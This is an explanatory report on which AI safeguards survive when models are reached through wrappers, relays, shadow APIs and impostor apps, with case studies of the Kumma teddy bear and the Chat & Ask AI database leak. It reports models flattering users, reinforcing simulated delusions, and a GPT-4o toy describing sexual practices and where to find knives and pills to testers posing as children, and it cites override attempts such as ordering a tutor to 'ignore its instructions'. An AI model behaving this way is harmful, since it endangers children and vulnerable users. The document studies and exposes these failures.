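# Safety guarantees when people reach AI models through third-party wrappers, resellers and impostor apps

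## Which safeguards belong to the model and which to the app around it

People use large language models such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude in two main ways. The company that trains the model (its developer) runs its own app, such as ChatGPT. It also sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive an answer. Tutoring services, companion apps, customer-service bots and talking toys use the API. Their users may know the model by name and assume that its developer's protections come with it.

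A safeguard here means any measure meant to prevent harm to users or by them, from trained refusals to privacy controls. Which safeguards reach a person depends on who provides their access to the model. A model that has learned to refuse a request will usually refuse it in another company's app too. But age checks and parental controls are features of the ChatGPT app, and another company does not get them by paying for the same model.

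### The parties and the routes

The official app is the shortest route. One company trains the model, writes the instructions that frame each conversation and holds the user's account.

An app maker, a company that builds a product on a model it did not train, adds a link to the chain. It normally buys access through the official API, either from the model developer or from a cloud company that the developer has authorised, as Microsoft is for its Azure OpenAI service. An app whose main function comes from the borrowed model is a wrapper. With each message from a user, the wrapper sends the model a system prompt: standing instructions that might set a persona, a list of permitted topics or a tone of voice. The user usually deals only with the app maker and never sees these instructions. An app store, chiefly Apple's App Store or Google Play, reviews the app and lists it, but the conversations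 do not pass through the store. (European and American laws have their own names for these parties, among them provider, deployer and operator.)

Some app makers and individuals buy access from a relay, a third-party service that passes API requests on to a model. Relays vary widely in how open they are. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls a relay a shadow API if it offers restricted models in regions the models' developers do not serve, sells that access using its own credentials and does not document where requests go. The paper excludes Azure OpenAI and OpenRouter, a large commercial relay that discloses its routing. High prices, payment barriers and regional bans drive customers to shadow APIs.

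Encryption protects a request on its way to the relay and again on its way to the model, but even an honest relay has to decrypt the request before sending it on. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the operator can therefore read the conversation, change the instructions, pick a different model or edit the answer. The operator can also store every message while returning correct replies, and users could not detect the storage from those replies.

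The last case is the impostor app, which uses another product's name, icon or look so that people mistake it for the real one. It may call the genuine model through an API, use a cheaper model, or use no model at all.

### What training fixes and what a system prompt can move

The safeguards that travel furthest are the ones a developer trains into the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for how its models should behave, shows where the limits lie. (In that document "developer" means the app maker, and a "system message" comes only from OpenAI. What app makers commonly call a system prompt is there a "developer message".)

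OpenAI's rules give every instruction a level of authority. Root rules are at the top, and nothing in a conversation can override them, not even OpenAI's own system messages. System-level rules come next. OpenAI can vary these by product or by the user's age, but app makers and users cannot change them. The app maker's instructions follow, then the user's, and finally guidelines on matters such as style, which context can override without an explicit instruction. When instructions conflict, the model should drop any that clash with a higher level or that a later instruction at the same level replaces. Text inside a web page or a quoted document has no authority by default.

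Three content rules show how the levels differ. The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm is a root rule, so no system prompt can lift it. The rule against erotica and extreme gore is a system-level rule, which OpenAI could lift but an app maker cannot. In October 2025, OpenAI was exploring how to allow such material in age-appropriate settings. The rule against gratuitous abuse is a user-level default, so a user who asks for a roast should get one, provided it avoids hateful content about protected groups, which a root rule prohibits.

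Most system prompts narrow what a model does. In OpenAI's examples, a recipe app's assistant declines a question about sports news, and a maths tutor withholds the full solution even when the student orders it to ignore its instructions. A prompt can also widen what the model does, such as by permitting insults or swearing, but it should fail where it conflicts with a root rule. An app maker's prompt telling a library assistant to print any book in full does not release the model from respecting copyright. A message announcing a "safety testing mode" does not unlock sexual content about minors, even when it carries OpenAI's own authority.

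Some defaults matter more than tone but, unlike the fixed rules, can be overridden, and they deserve more attention from anyone choosing an app for a child or a vulnerable adult. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists truthfulness, objectivity and avoiding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the overridable defaults. An app maker can override truthfulness and objectivity, but only with an explicit instruction. A companion app can therefore ask for a character that takes the user's side on nearly everything, and the model should comply unless doing so would break a fixed rule.

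In ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI commits to three further principles: easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, openness about the important rules behind the model's behaviour, and no customisation that overrides anything above the guideline level. It encourages API customers to follow the same principles but does not require them to, beyond what its usage policies demand. OpenAI explains that the principles may not make sense in every product, and that users can always turn to ChatGPT for a transparent experience. The second reason holds only if users know which product they are using.

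A root rule is a target for training, not a restriction enforced by software, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully meet these targets. Training can lag behind a new rule or teach something that contradicts it, and a model that answered correctly in training can still fail in situations that training did not cover.

The model also works with little context. In an API application, it cannot determine whether there is an end user distinct from the app maker, let alone whether that user is 14. OpenAI adds that a model rarely has information about the safeguards outside it. Refusals based on a request's wording therefore work well across apps, but someone has to supply information about the user before the model can refuse based on who is asking.

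### The layers outside the model

The developer can add checks on its side of the API that the customer does not control. OpenAI says it blocks specific requests, monitors for unusual activity and acts on reports. It also automatically monitors for breaches of its usage policy and, after human review, may refer cases of imminent serious physical harm to the police. These checks have to catch abuses such as spam and scams, in which the text looks harmless and the harm comes from how someone uses it. The developer's strongest penalty is closing the account, and Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI warns of suspension for reselling its API from unsupported countries.

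Monitoring works differently through a wrapper because the account belongs to the app maker, not to the person typing, as it does in ChatGPT. Thousands of users may share that one API account. The model's developer can cut off a careless app maker, but it has no account relationship with the app's users and so cannot easily warn or protect an individual user.

The customer can change the system prompt and a few technical settings, such as how randomly the model chooses words and how long it reasons before answering. It can add its own filters before and after the model, or choose a different model. It can also send the model a made-up conversation history, including replies the model never gave. However, OpenAI may insert system messages without the customer knowing their contents, or even that they exist.

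The official app adds safeguards of its own, including many for teenagers. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes content protections for users who give an age under 18 at sign-up, parental controls, break reminders in long sessions and local crisis helplines that appear inside ChatGPT. In December 2025 the company was also beginning to roll out a model that predicts whether an account belongs to a minor. When the evidence is weak, ChatGPT is to default to the under-18 experience and let adults verify their age. Under the accompanying principles, the model should take extra care with self-harm, romantic or sexualised roleplay, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

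These principles are part of the model's rules, so in theory they could apply anywhere, but in practice they need a signal of the user's age. ChatGPT can get one from sign-up data and from the age predictor, which OpenAI announced for ChatGPT's consumer plans. A wrapper that never asks its users' age has no comparable signal to pass to the model.

The developer relies on its usage policy, the contract terms for its customers, to fill the gap. These terms can require an app maker to protect its users, as developers' rules on products for minors do, but the app maker still has to build the age check. The developer learns of a breach through monitoring, a complaint or a journalist, usually after the app has reached the public.

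### The same model in the app and through the API

Several research groups compared official apps with their APIs in 2026 and found that models with the same name behaved differently in the app than through the API. The differences were not always in the expected direction.

On plain content moderation, the official app tends to be stricter than the API. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini and ChatGPT with sensitive statements through both the web app and the API and found systematic differences. According to Lantern, an online corpus of research findings, the test used 100 statements with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. With GPT-4o as the judge, the web apps moderated 18% of the time, against 9% for Gemini's API and 13% for ChatGPT's. A separate classifier put the shares at 82% for the web apps and 58% for the APIs. The ChatGPT web app was 15.6 times as restrictive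 as the API with Claude as judge, but 1.4 times with GPT-4o. The web apps were stricter overall under every judge, but the size of the gap varied so much between judges that no single figure is very informative. The gap also varied by subject. In Lantern's breakdown, Gemini's web app moderated statements about sexuality seven times as often as its API, the two did not differ on hate speech, and the API was stricter on miscellaneous offensive topics. Neither Google nor OpenAI discloses these differences in policy.

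On flattery, though, official apps seem to do worse than the API. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports more sycophancy in the app than through the API for three of four models. The exception was DeepSeek, which on moral questions was sycophantic 82.3% of the time through the API and 43.0% in its app. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of posts about personal disputes, the second a version of the first with the moral positions reversed, and counted how often a model sided with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better through the API by 28.4 percentage points, and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast mode by 19. Taken together, these tests suggest that official apps both block more and flatter more. A user who moves to a wrapper may lose some of the blocking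 and get less flattery, depending on the wrapper maker's prompt.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the cases that alarm parents and clinicians. The researchers had another model play a user sliding into conspiracy thinking, mania or psychosis, and ran 14 scenarios for 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, in the app and through the API. Two research assistants graded every reply. ChatGPT-4o referred the simulated user to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API, which means the API version almost never did so. The API version also showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and bad advice). With ChatGPT-5, the app was somewhat worse than the API.

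The mismatch is more troubling because OpenAI offers those two API versions so that outsiders can test how the chat models behave. The API's behaviour also changed over time under the same model name. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5's API with mid-August tests on the same prompts. In August, harmful behaviours outweighed protective ones about tenfold, but by October that ratio had roughly reversed.

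The sample is small (56 conversations), and the two graders agreed only moderately. The API requests also went through a relay, OpenRouter. Noise alone is unlikely to explain the forty-fold gap in referrals, but it could explain the smaller difference for ChatGPT-5.

Other tests found no consistent direction in the difference between API and app. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave seven models psychological questionnaires and found less hostility through the API, although the paper says one might expect the app to have stronger restrictions. That result is weak evidence of how the models behave in real conversations because it relies on questionnaire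 answers.

An app maker who copies the official app's settings may not reproduce its behaviour. Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues sent identical questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the official apps and the API, within seconds of each other and with personalisation off. The API scored an average of 3.4 points higher for accuracy on tests that mostly measured general ability, with some on social bias and sycophancy. They then added publicly circulated copies of the apps' system prompts to the API requests. The answers became less consistent from one run to the next, as they are in the apps, but the average gap in scores barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. This gap is larger than the 3.4-point average because it counts differences in both directions, and it covers only the five systems with available prompts. Changing the randomness and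 reasoning settings did not explain the gap either.

The copied prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the companies do not confirm that the app and the API run the same version of a model. With those reservations, the result means that an app maker cannot reproduce ChatGPT's behaviour by paying for its model and copying its prompt. It also limits what a buyer can learn from a safety score. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) points out that most benchmarks query the API and assume that the results hold for public chatbots. A wrapper differs even more from what was tested, because it adds a prompt and filters that were in neither the official app nor the benchmark, so it makes sense to test the finished product.

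### Safeguards by route

The table applies these rules to each route. "Kept" means the model developer's safeguard still operates, though it may fail in a given case. "App maker" means the user has the protection only if the app maker builds or preserves it.

| Safeguard | Official app | Wrapper on the official API | Wrapper through a relay that discloses its route | Wrapper on a shadow API | Impostor app |
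|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rules trained into the model | Kept | Kept | Kept, if the relay forwards faithfully | Lost if another model answers | Lost if another model, or none, answers |
| Defaults on honesty, flattery and abuse | Kept, unless the user changes them | App maker | App maker | App maker; lost if another model answers | Lost |
| Developer's monitoring and bans | Kept, for the user's account | Kept, for the app maker's account | Kept, for whichever account sends the request | Lost for the user; at most the reseller's account is visible | Lost for the user |
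| Age prediction and under-18 mode | Kept | App maker | App maker | App maker | Lost |
| Parental controls | Kept | App maker | App maker | App maker | Lost |
| Helplines and break reminders in the app | Kept | App maker | App maker | App maker | Lost |
| Control over stored conversations | Kept | App maker | App maker and relay | App maker, with an unknown reseller also able to store | Lost |

The operator of an impostor app could build any of these protections, but the table lists them as lost because the user chose the app for safeguards that belong to a different product.

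Suppose a 14-year-old types, "Maybe everyone would be better off if I just went away for good." OpenAI uses that sentence in its rules as an example of indirect language that can signal a risk to life. The model should respond with support, make clear that the user is not alone and point to people who can help.

In the official app, the message is linked to an account. If the teenager gave a true age, or the age predictor correctly identified them as under 18, the under-18 protections are already on, and the reply should steer the teenager towards a trusted adult and, if the danger is immediate, towards emergency services. The app can display a local helpline. A parent who has set up parental controls has some control over what the teenager's ChatGPT does. OpenAI can see the message and the account, and can change the model, the app or both if replies like this one go wrong.

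When a teenager uses a wrapper, the app maker receives their messages first. It can store or screen them, show its own helpline, or do nothing before sending them to the model along with its system prompt. The model's root rule on self-harm still applies, and a system prompt that casts the model as a devoted best friend should not override it, but the model may have no indication that the user is a child. OpenAI receives the request from a business customer, and if the app maker did not ask for the user's age, only the teenager knows it. Any settings a parent has chosen in ChatGPT do not apply in the wrapper.

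The teenager would notice no difference if the app maker bought its access from a shadow API, but the reseller could also read and keep the message, and it would decide which model replies. If it forwards the request to the promised model, the root rule still applies, and the developer sees only the reseller's account. If it substitutes a cheaper model, the reply depends on that model's training. Zhang and colleagues found that harmfulness scores on shadow APIs ranged from below the official model's score to nearly twice as high. The app maker may also be deceived, and may have promised its users in good faith a model that never received the message.

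Teenagers are worst off with an impostor app, because people trust the familiar name. A parent who has read about ChatGPT's teen protections may see the icon on the phone and assume those protections are on. The app's operator can read the whole conversation, while OpenAI may receive nothing, or may receive a request that looks like any other customer's. The app store never sees the conversation, but it is the only party outside the app that can take the app off sale.

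## A children's toy built on GPT-4o

Kumma is a teddy bear with a speaker zipped inside. FoloToy, a Singapore-based company, was selling it for $99 in 2025. A child held down a button in the bear's paw and spoke, and the bear answered in a friendly voice. By default, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many adults knew from ChatGPT, generated the answers. Kumma was therefore a GPT-4o wrapper whose user might be four years old.

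The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that publishes an annual toy safety report, tested the bear in 2025. PIRG recorded which model was running when the bear gave its worst answers. Outsiders can rarely do this with a finished product.

### Three toys and one list of questions

For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys for under $200 each. The toys were Kumma; Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio (unrelated to xAI's model of the same name); Miko 3, a small wheeled robot with a screen; and Robot MINI, a plastic robot that could not stay online long enough to test. Curio marketed its rocket for ages 3 to 12, and Miko marketed its robot for ages 5 to 10. FoloToy gave no age range for Kumma.

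The testers asked each of the three working toys where to find dangerous household objects, what it knew about sex, drugs and violence, and how it felt about the user leaving. They asked about mature topics early in a conversation and again in sessions of ten minutes to an hour. They set the user's age to five on Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma had no age setting. No children took part, and developmental psychologists reviewed the method.

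In short exchanges, all three toys mostly deflected questions about mature topics. Miko 3 suggested asking a grown-up, and Grok said it wasn't sure and changed the subject. Kumma tended to give some information before redirecting. Their answers about dangerous objects differed more. Grok told the testers where to look for plastic bags, and Miko 3 told them where to look for plastic bags and matches. Kumma gave likely places for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, though it sometimes also advised the user to ask an adult.

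Unlike the other toys, Kumma became steadily more explicit in longer sessions. Grok kept to its limits on subjects such as weapons, even when a pretend game about Norse warriors made them relevant. Miko 3, in its ordinary mode, treated every question as the start of a new conversation, which made it less engaging but left no long exchange in which its filters could weaken. When a tester mentioned one sexual topic to Kumma after some harmless talk, the bear explained it, listed variations and asked which the user would like to explore. In sessions of up to an hour, it described sexual practices in detail and brought up role-play themes built on adults' authority over children, which the testers had not mentioned.

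OpenAI had already acknowledged this weakness in August 2025, when it said its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. Such safeguards are a poor fit for a companion toy, whose selling point is that a child can keep talking to it.

PIRG's testers were adults who asked persistently, and PIRG concedes that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way. But the bear also raised new sexual topics by itself, and that finding does not depend on a child knowing the right words. The toys gave different answers to the same question on different tries, so the published conversations do not establish a failure rate. PIRG also did not ask GPT-4o the same questions outside the bear, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour came from the model and how much from FoloToy's settings.

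Some of the other faults had little to do with any model's training. Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own wake phrase as the name of a shooting game for older players and began chatting about the game. When a tester asked how it would feel if the tester left, it answered that it would be "very sad". Its maker sold a subscription with daily time limits, but the limits did not apply to the robot, and the parents' app reported 19 minutes of use in a week when the testers had used it for over an hour. FoloToy advertised a dashboard for monitoring a child's experience, but PIRG found that it told parents nothing about the child's use. The maker of any wrapper is responsible for building these controls, and neither Miko nor FoloToy built them well.

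### Which model gave which answer

FoloToy let owners choose the bear's AI model on a website, and PIRG's testers used at least two of the options. Kumma said where to find dangerous objects and held the explicit conversations while running on GPT-4o, the default. It gave the step-by-step instructions for lighting a match while running on Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral.

Later news coverage confused which model produced which answers. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* attributes the tips on finding knives, pills and matches to Mistral, but PIRG's own account attributes them to GPT-4o. Other coverage listed the match instructions among the reasons for OpenAI to act, although OpenAI's model did not produce them.

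The difference limits what any one developer can fix. OpenAI could retrain GPT-4o or cut off FoloToy, but neither would change what a child hears about matches when the bear runs on Mistral's model. OpenAI's safety record also wouldn't help a parent judge the bear once someone in the house had picked another company's model from the menu.

### Suspension, audit and return to sale

The events after the report moved quickly, and then became harder to follow.

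- 13 November 2025: PIRG published its findings.
- 14 November: OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy "for violating our policies", as Landymore reports in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*. FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only Kumma. Within days of the report it had paused sales of all its products and begun what it called a company-wide safety audit.
- 24 November: FoloToy put Kumma and its other toys back on sale, after "a full week" of review and testing by its own account. The website for choosing a model now listed two versions of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released that month.
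- December 2025: PIRG reported that Kumma no longer taught children to light matches or talked about kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.
- March 2026: OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1.
- November 2026: PIRG's next annual report found the bear's earlier problems fixed but its model harder to identify than the year before, as Pendley (2026) recounts in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*.

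It is doubtful that OpenAI ever restored FoloToy's access, despite the headline. Landymore inferred that it had from the two GPT-5.1 options on FoloToy's website, and neither company answered his questions. OpenAI's later statement to PIRG used the word "still", which implies that the suspension had never ended.

Several explanations could reconcile that statement with FoloToy's advertising. FoloToy may have made a false claim about its model. It may have opened a new account under another name, which PIRG's sign-up test later showed would not have been difficult. It may have used one of the models whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to run, but GPT-5.1 is not among them, so the label would still be wrong. A relay could also have supplied the real GPT-5.1 through somebody else's account. According to other reports, the relaunched bear runs on Coze, a chatbot-building platform from TikTok's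 owner ByteDance, but that is also unconfirmed.

Until the suspension of 14 November 2025, Kumma ran on GPT-4o unless its owner chose otherwise. From the relaunch, FoloToy offered models under OpenAI's name, but nobody outside the company has established which model answers by default. PIRG's later tests show that the bear improved, but they cannot show whether the cause was a new model, a better filter or a stricter system prompt. FoloToy credited stronger content moderation and new safety rules that it applied through its cloud system.

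Pendley, a trial lawyer who works on children's safety online, points out that a company that can use this cloud system to make a toy safer remotely can also use it to make the toy worse, and the family may not notice either change. A bear that passes a test in November may be running different software by February.

By suspending the toymaker's account, a developer can withdraw its model at once from all the bears already in children's bedrooms, because they depend on the toymaker's access to a model. Halting sales does nothing about those bears. Suspension is less effective for Kumma because it offers alternative models, so the bear can keep talking using another company's model.

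### Age limits for chatbots and for toys

Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13, and those aged 13 to 18 need a parent's consent. OpenAI also confirmed to Murray and colleagues that it prohibits under-13s from using its services. Yet it lets toymakers build products for that age group, and in 2025 it announced a partnership with Mattel, the maker of Barbie.

Both can be true partly because the toymaker, not the child, accepts OpenAI's terms. When PIRG asked about this, OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require customers to "keep minors safe" and forbid exposing them to graphic self-harm, sexual or violent content. OpenAI also said it gives customers some tools for detecting harmful content, but PIRG could not establish whether toymakers have to use them.

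Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that Meta and xAI also bar under-13s from their chatbots, while Anthropic sets the minimum age at 18. Google has the strictest rule for other companies' products, forbidding developers to use its AI in anything intended for minors. PIRG still found at least five toys online whose sellers claimed to use Google's Gemini models.

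| Developer | Minimum age for its own chatbot | What it asked PIRG about children at sign-up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13, with parental consent to 18 | Nothing |
| Meta | 13 | Nothing |
| xAI | 13 | Nothing |
| Anthropic | 18 | Whether the product was for minors |

NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that PIRG counted more than two dozen toys, across all developers, that sellers advertised as running on leading models. Those figures measure advertising, and a seller can put "Gemini" or "ChatGPT" on a listing without buying access to either, as FoloToy may have done with GPT-5.1. Google has a problem in all five cases, because either its ban does not keep its models out of toys or sellers are using its name to reassure parents about toys that run on something else.

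### Fifteen minutes to build a bear

For a March 2026 report, PIRG staff signed up for access with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic to test how hard it is to become an AI developer's customer. PIRG found that the first four asked "no substantive vetting questions" and required little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked how the testers intended to use its models and whether they planned a product for minors.

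The testers then built a chatbot simulating an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each. According to NBC News, the three were Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so Anthropic's question did not stop the testers from building the bear.

The sign-up test is weak evidence of what happens after a product launches. A company selling thousands of bears would send far more traffic than a tester with a prototype does in fifteen minutes, and a developer might notice it later. The test does show that four large developers gave access without learning that a customer wanted to make something for children, at the one moment when asking would have taken almost no effort.

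Asking customers whether they plan to make a product for children is useful even though they can lie. The AI company can send its rules to toymakers that answer honestly, test their products or watch their accounts more closely, and a false answer on file makes it easier to justify closing an account. RJ Cross, one of PIRG's authors, told Landymore that in the companies' place she would at least want a list of everyone who had said they planned to make a product for kids.

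### How developers enforce the rules

In response to the sign-up test, OpenAI told PIRG that its rules bind every developer using the API and that it enforces them after sign-up. It said it runs classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as sexual content) to help stop its services being used to harm minors, and acts against developers once it determines they have broken the rules.

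A toy is a hard case for such a classifier. Adults may discuss sex with a chatbot within wide limits, but the same conversation is a breach when the user is a child. In a toy like Kumma, software usually converts the child's speech to text before the model receives it, which removes the voice that would have identified a small child. PIRG's testers also used vocabulary that would lead any reader of the transcript to guess that the speaker was an adult.

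The best clue may be the system prompt, because a toymaker that wants a model to behave like a young child's teddy bear will normally have to say so there, and the developer can read it. The developer could search for prompts that describe toys or small children and apply stricter checks to those accounts. In its statement to PIRG, OpenAI mentions classifiers but nothing of this kind.

An app maker can attach an end-user identifier to each request, a code that stands for one of its users without revealing a name. If one person among thousands is trying to produce abusive material, the model's developer can trace the requests to that person and need not punish the whole app. However, the code doesn't include the user's age, and in a toy without individual logins it would identify at most the bear, not the child using it. It is also of little use when the product itself is at fault and every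 child who owns one is exposed.

The remaining safeguard is suspension, which in FoloToy's case followed publicity. The bear was on sale, its product page named GPT-4o, and PIRG had held hour-long explicit conversations through it. OpenAI announced the suspension the day after PIRG's report came out. Its classifiers may have flagged the account earlier, but OpenAI did not say so. Its statements to PIRG also included no figures, such as how many app makers it has suspended over risks to minors or how many of those cases began with its own monitoring. Without such figures, a parent cannot tell whether the system usually works or whether FoloToy was suspended only because PIRG happened to test its toy.

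Suspension also works only as well as the sign-up check that should stop a banned company from returning. Developers have the same problem when they ban resellers.

### Should the toymaker carry the duty?

The developers' central point is sound. A toymaker chooses which age group it sells to, writes the system prompt, sets how long the toy remembers a conversation and deals with the parents. OpenAI controls none of this, and a model that treated every API user as a possible four-year-old would be useless to a hospital or a law firm.

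PIRG's results support this. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive children's data from its toys, so its rocket probably relied at least in part on the same supplier as Kumma. Yet the rocket refused most of the questions that Kumma answered. Miko chose to wipe the conversation after each question, a choice no model developer could have made for it. FoloToy fixed Kumma's worst behaviour within weeks once it had a reason to.

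But FoloToy could have done that work before it sold any bears. It knew it was selling a teddy bear, yet it shipped one with no age setting, no usable parental controls and no public promise of robust guardrails. OpenAI's terms required FoloToy to protect minors, but the terms alone did not ensure that it did.

Toymakers that do add guardrails have also fallen short. In January 2026 the children's media group Common Sense Media published separate tests of AI toys, all of which had guardrails on sensitive topics, and judged 27% of the toys' outputs inappropriate for children, including content on self-harm and drugs (Common Sense Media, 2026). The share depends on what the testers asked, so it does not predict how often a child would hear such things in ordinary play. In one exchange, described in Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026), a tester posing as a child asked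 Miko 3 for a good place to jump from, and the robot suggested the roof or a window and added a reminder to be safe. Two months earlier, Miko 3 had mostly deflected PIRG's questions. A toy can pass one group's test and fail another's, which is a reason for more than one group to test it.

Cross, of PIRG, finds it contradictory that AI companies which have released no child-safe version of their own chatbots let anyone with a credit card build a children's product on the same technology. In her view, they leave child safety to "unvetted third parties" and take no further responsibility for it. Faye Park, PIRG's president, also complained in an email to supporters, *AI chatbots aren't for kids* (Park, 2026), that they were handing this responsibility to companies "we know nothing about".

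The two sides are partly answering different questions. The developers are right that the toymaker is best placed to build the protection. It does not follow that the toymaker should be the only one to confirm that the protection exists, and the developers' argument needs somebody to do that. A developer cannot see the child, but it can see its own customer. It can ask what the customer makes, and it can buy the toy and talk to it for an hour, which is all PIRG did. (Proposals to make such vetting compulsory raise costs of their own for small app makers.)

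Parents cannot easily check these toys themselves. In a January 2026 letter, more than 100 organisations and experts complained that toymakers and AI companies tell buyers little about how the products work (Fairplay, *100+ Experts and Organizations Urge Transparency from AI Toy Companies*, 2026). Sometimes even the toymaker is unknown. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a plush toy for children aged three that answered a question about sex with a crisis message about self-harm. Nobody could find out who made it. A crisis message is a sensible safeguard in a chatbot for adults and teenagers, but it does not protect a three-year-old who asks about something else. A rule that leaves the app maker to fix such problems cannot be enforced when nobody knows who the maker is.

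A year after the Kumma report, PIRG found the same faults in other toys. It tested seven chatbot toys for its November 2026 report, and two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous items. Their filters also became less reliable as conversations went on, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys PIRG had flagged. More than 155 child safety organisations and experts then asked Amazon and eBay to withdraw certain AI toys until independent testers had examined them, and to notify and refund families who already owned one. By 3 December, Amazon was removing many AI toys from its store and introducing strict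 controls on new ones (Ulanoff, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, 2026).

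## A chat app that exposed its users' conversations

PIRG found Kumma's faults by talking to the bear, but poor storage is harder to notice because an app can answer normally while outsiders can read everything its users type. In January 2026 a security researcher who goes by Harry found this fault in Chat & Ask AI, whose maker, Codeway, claims more than 50 million users for the app. Codeway was founded in Istanbul in 2020, according to Geekspin's *Millions of private AI chats were just leaked to the public*. Chat & Ask AI is a wrapper that lets users choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the leak came from Codeway's own database.

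### Why a wrapper keeps its own copy

A model reached through an API does not normally retain earlier messages, so the app resends them with each follow-up question. The app also needs the history to show people their old chats.

Some of OpenAI's API services store conversations for customers, one for 30 days by default and another until the customer deletes them. But a conversation stored at OpenAI is no use when the user switches to Claude, so an app that offers several companies' models has good reason to keep its own record. Some app makers keep their own record as well as OpenAI's. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *New "Chat Completions Logs" feature in API Platform*, a customer hopes to compare OpenAI's logs with "the history maintained within my own backend system".

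For a while, then, both the model developer and the app maker hold a copy of each message. (A relay between them could keep a third.)

### How outsiders could read the database

Codeway used Firebase, a Google service that gives apps a ready-made database, file storage and sign-in system. A phone app can query a Firebase database directly, using a project ID to find it. Oude Reimer (2025) explains in *Tea continued* that this ID is a simple name that anyone can extract from the app and that was never meant to be secret. Firebase relies on security rules to protect the data. These are conditions it checks each time someone requests data.

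According to Google Cloud's *Fix insecure rules*, a new database set up in the Firebase console denies all access until the developer changes its rules. A safe rule lets each account read only its own records. Google warns against the shortcuts of allowing access to everyone or to any signed-in user, which keeps nobody out if anyone can sign up.

Codeway seems to have made the second mistake. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* attributes the leak to a setup that let anyone become an "authenticated" user and reach the stored data. The article relies on Harry's account and on emails the outlet viewed. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) instead describes rules set to public, which require no sign-in, as one of the most common Firebase errors.

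In *1.4 Billion user records exposed by insecure Firebase instances*, a researcher who publishes as MrBruh reports that the Firebase console displayed a warning when he set the access rules to admit everyone, but not when he set them to admit any signed-in user. Google told him in January 2026 that it emails customers weekly about both settings and was considering a console warning for the second. It otherwise declined to act, because some apps make their data public on purpose and Google cannot tell which ones. That is a good reason not to block the setting, but Google could add a warning without breaking any apps.

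### What Harry counted and what he read

Harry told 404 Media that he had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. He extracted and analysed a sample of 60,000 users and a million messages, about 0.3% of the total, so the larger figures measure what he could have read. A researcher can query Firebase for the number of records without downloading them, as MrBruh did, but it is unclear whether Harry got his totals that way.

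The research lab CovertLabs gave different figures in Firehound, its public registry of apps that leak data. In January, the registry listed Chat & Ask AI as having exposed more than 406 million records from over 18 million users, according to 9to5Mac's *Firehound is a huge repository of App Store apps exposing data*. AppleInsider's *Highly insecure AI apps in the App Store* adds that 380 million of those records were messages, and that the total also included files and other records.

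The two message counts, 380 million and 300 million, still differ. Growth between the counts cannot explain this, because 404 Media's figure is lower for messages and higher for users. Deleted chats, duplicate records or different definitions of a user might explain it. The counts also don't confirm each other, since Harry also set up Firehound. The safest reading is that hundreds of millions of messages were exposed, from roughly 20 million accounts, some of which may belong to the same person.

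The files contained each user's complete chat history, the time of each chat, the name they had given the chatbot, their settings and the model they had picked. People had asked how to kill themselves painlessly, how to make meth and how to hack various apps, and some had asked for help writing suicide notes.

It is less certain how easily a stranger could have matched those chats to a person. heise online's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps* lists names and email addresses among the exposed data, and TechRadar's *Welcome to the ‘AI slop’ security crisis* lists phone numbers and email addresses. Both articles rely on Firehound. 404 Media's description of the user files mentions no contact details. Even without contact details, people often identify themselves in what they type.

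### Codeway's response and the time before it

According to Malwarebytes, the same fault also exposed users of Codeway's other apps. Codeway reportedly fixed the problem in all its apps within hours of hearing from Harry, who then took the apps off the registry. Codeway did not respond to a request for comment from Fox News.

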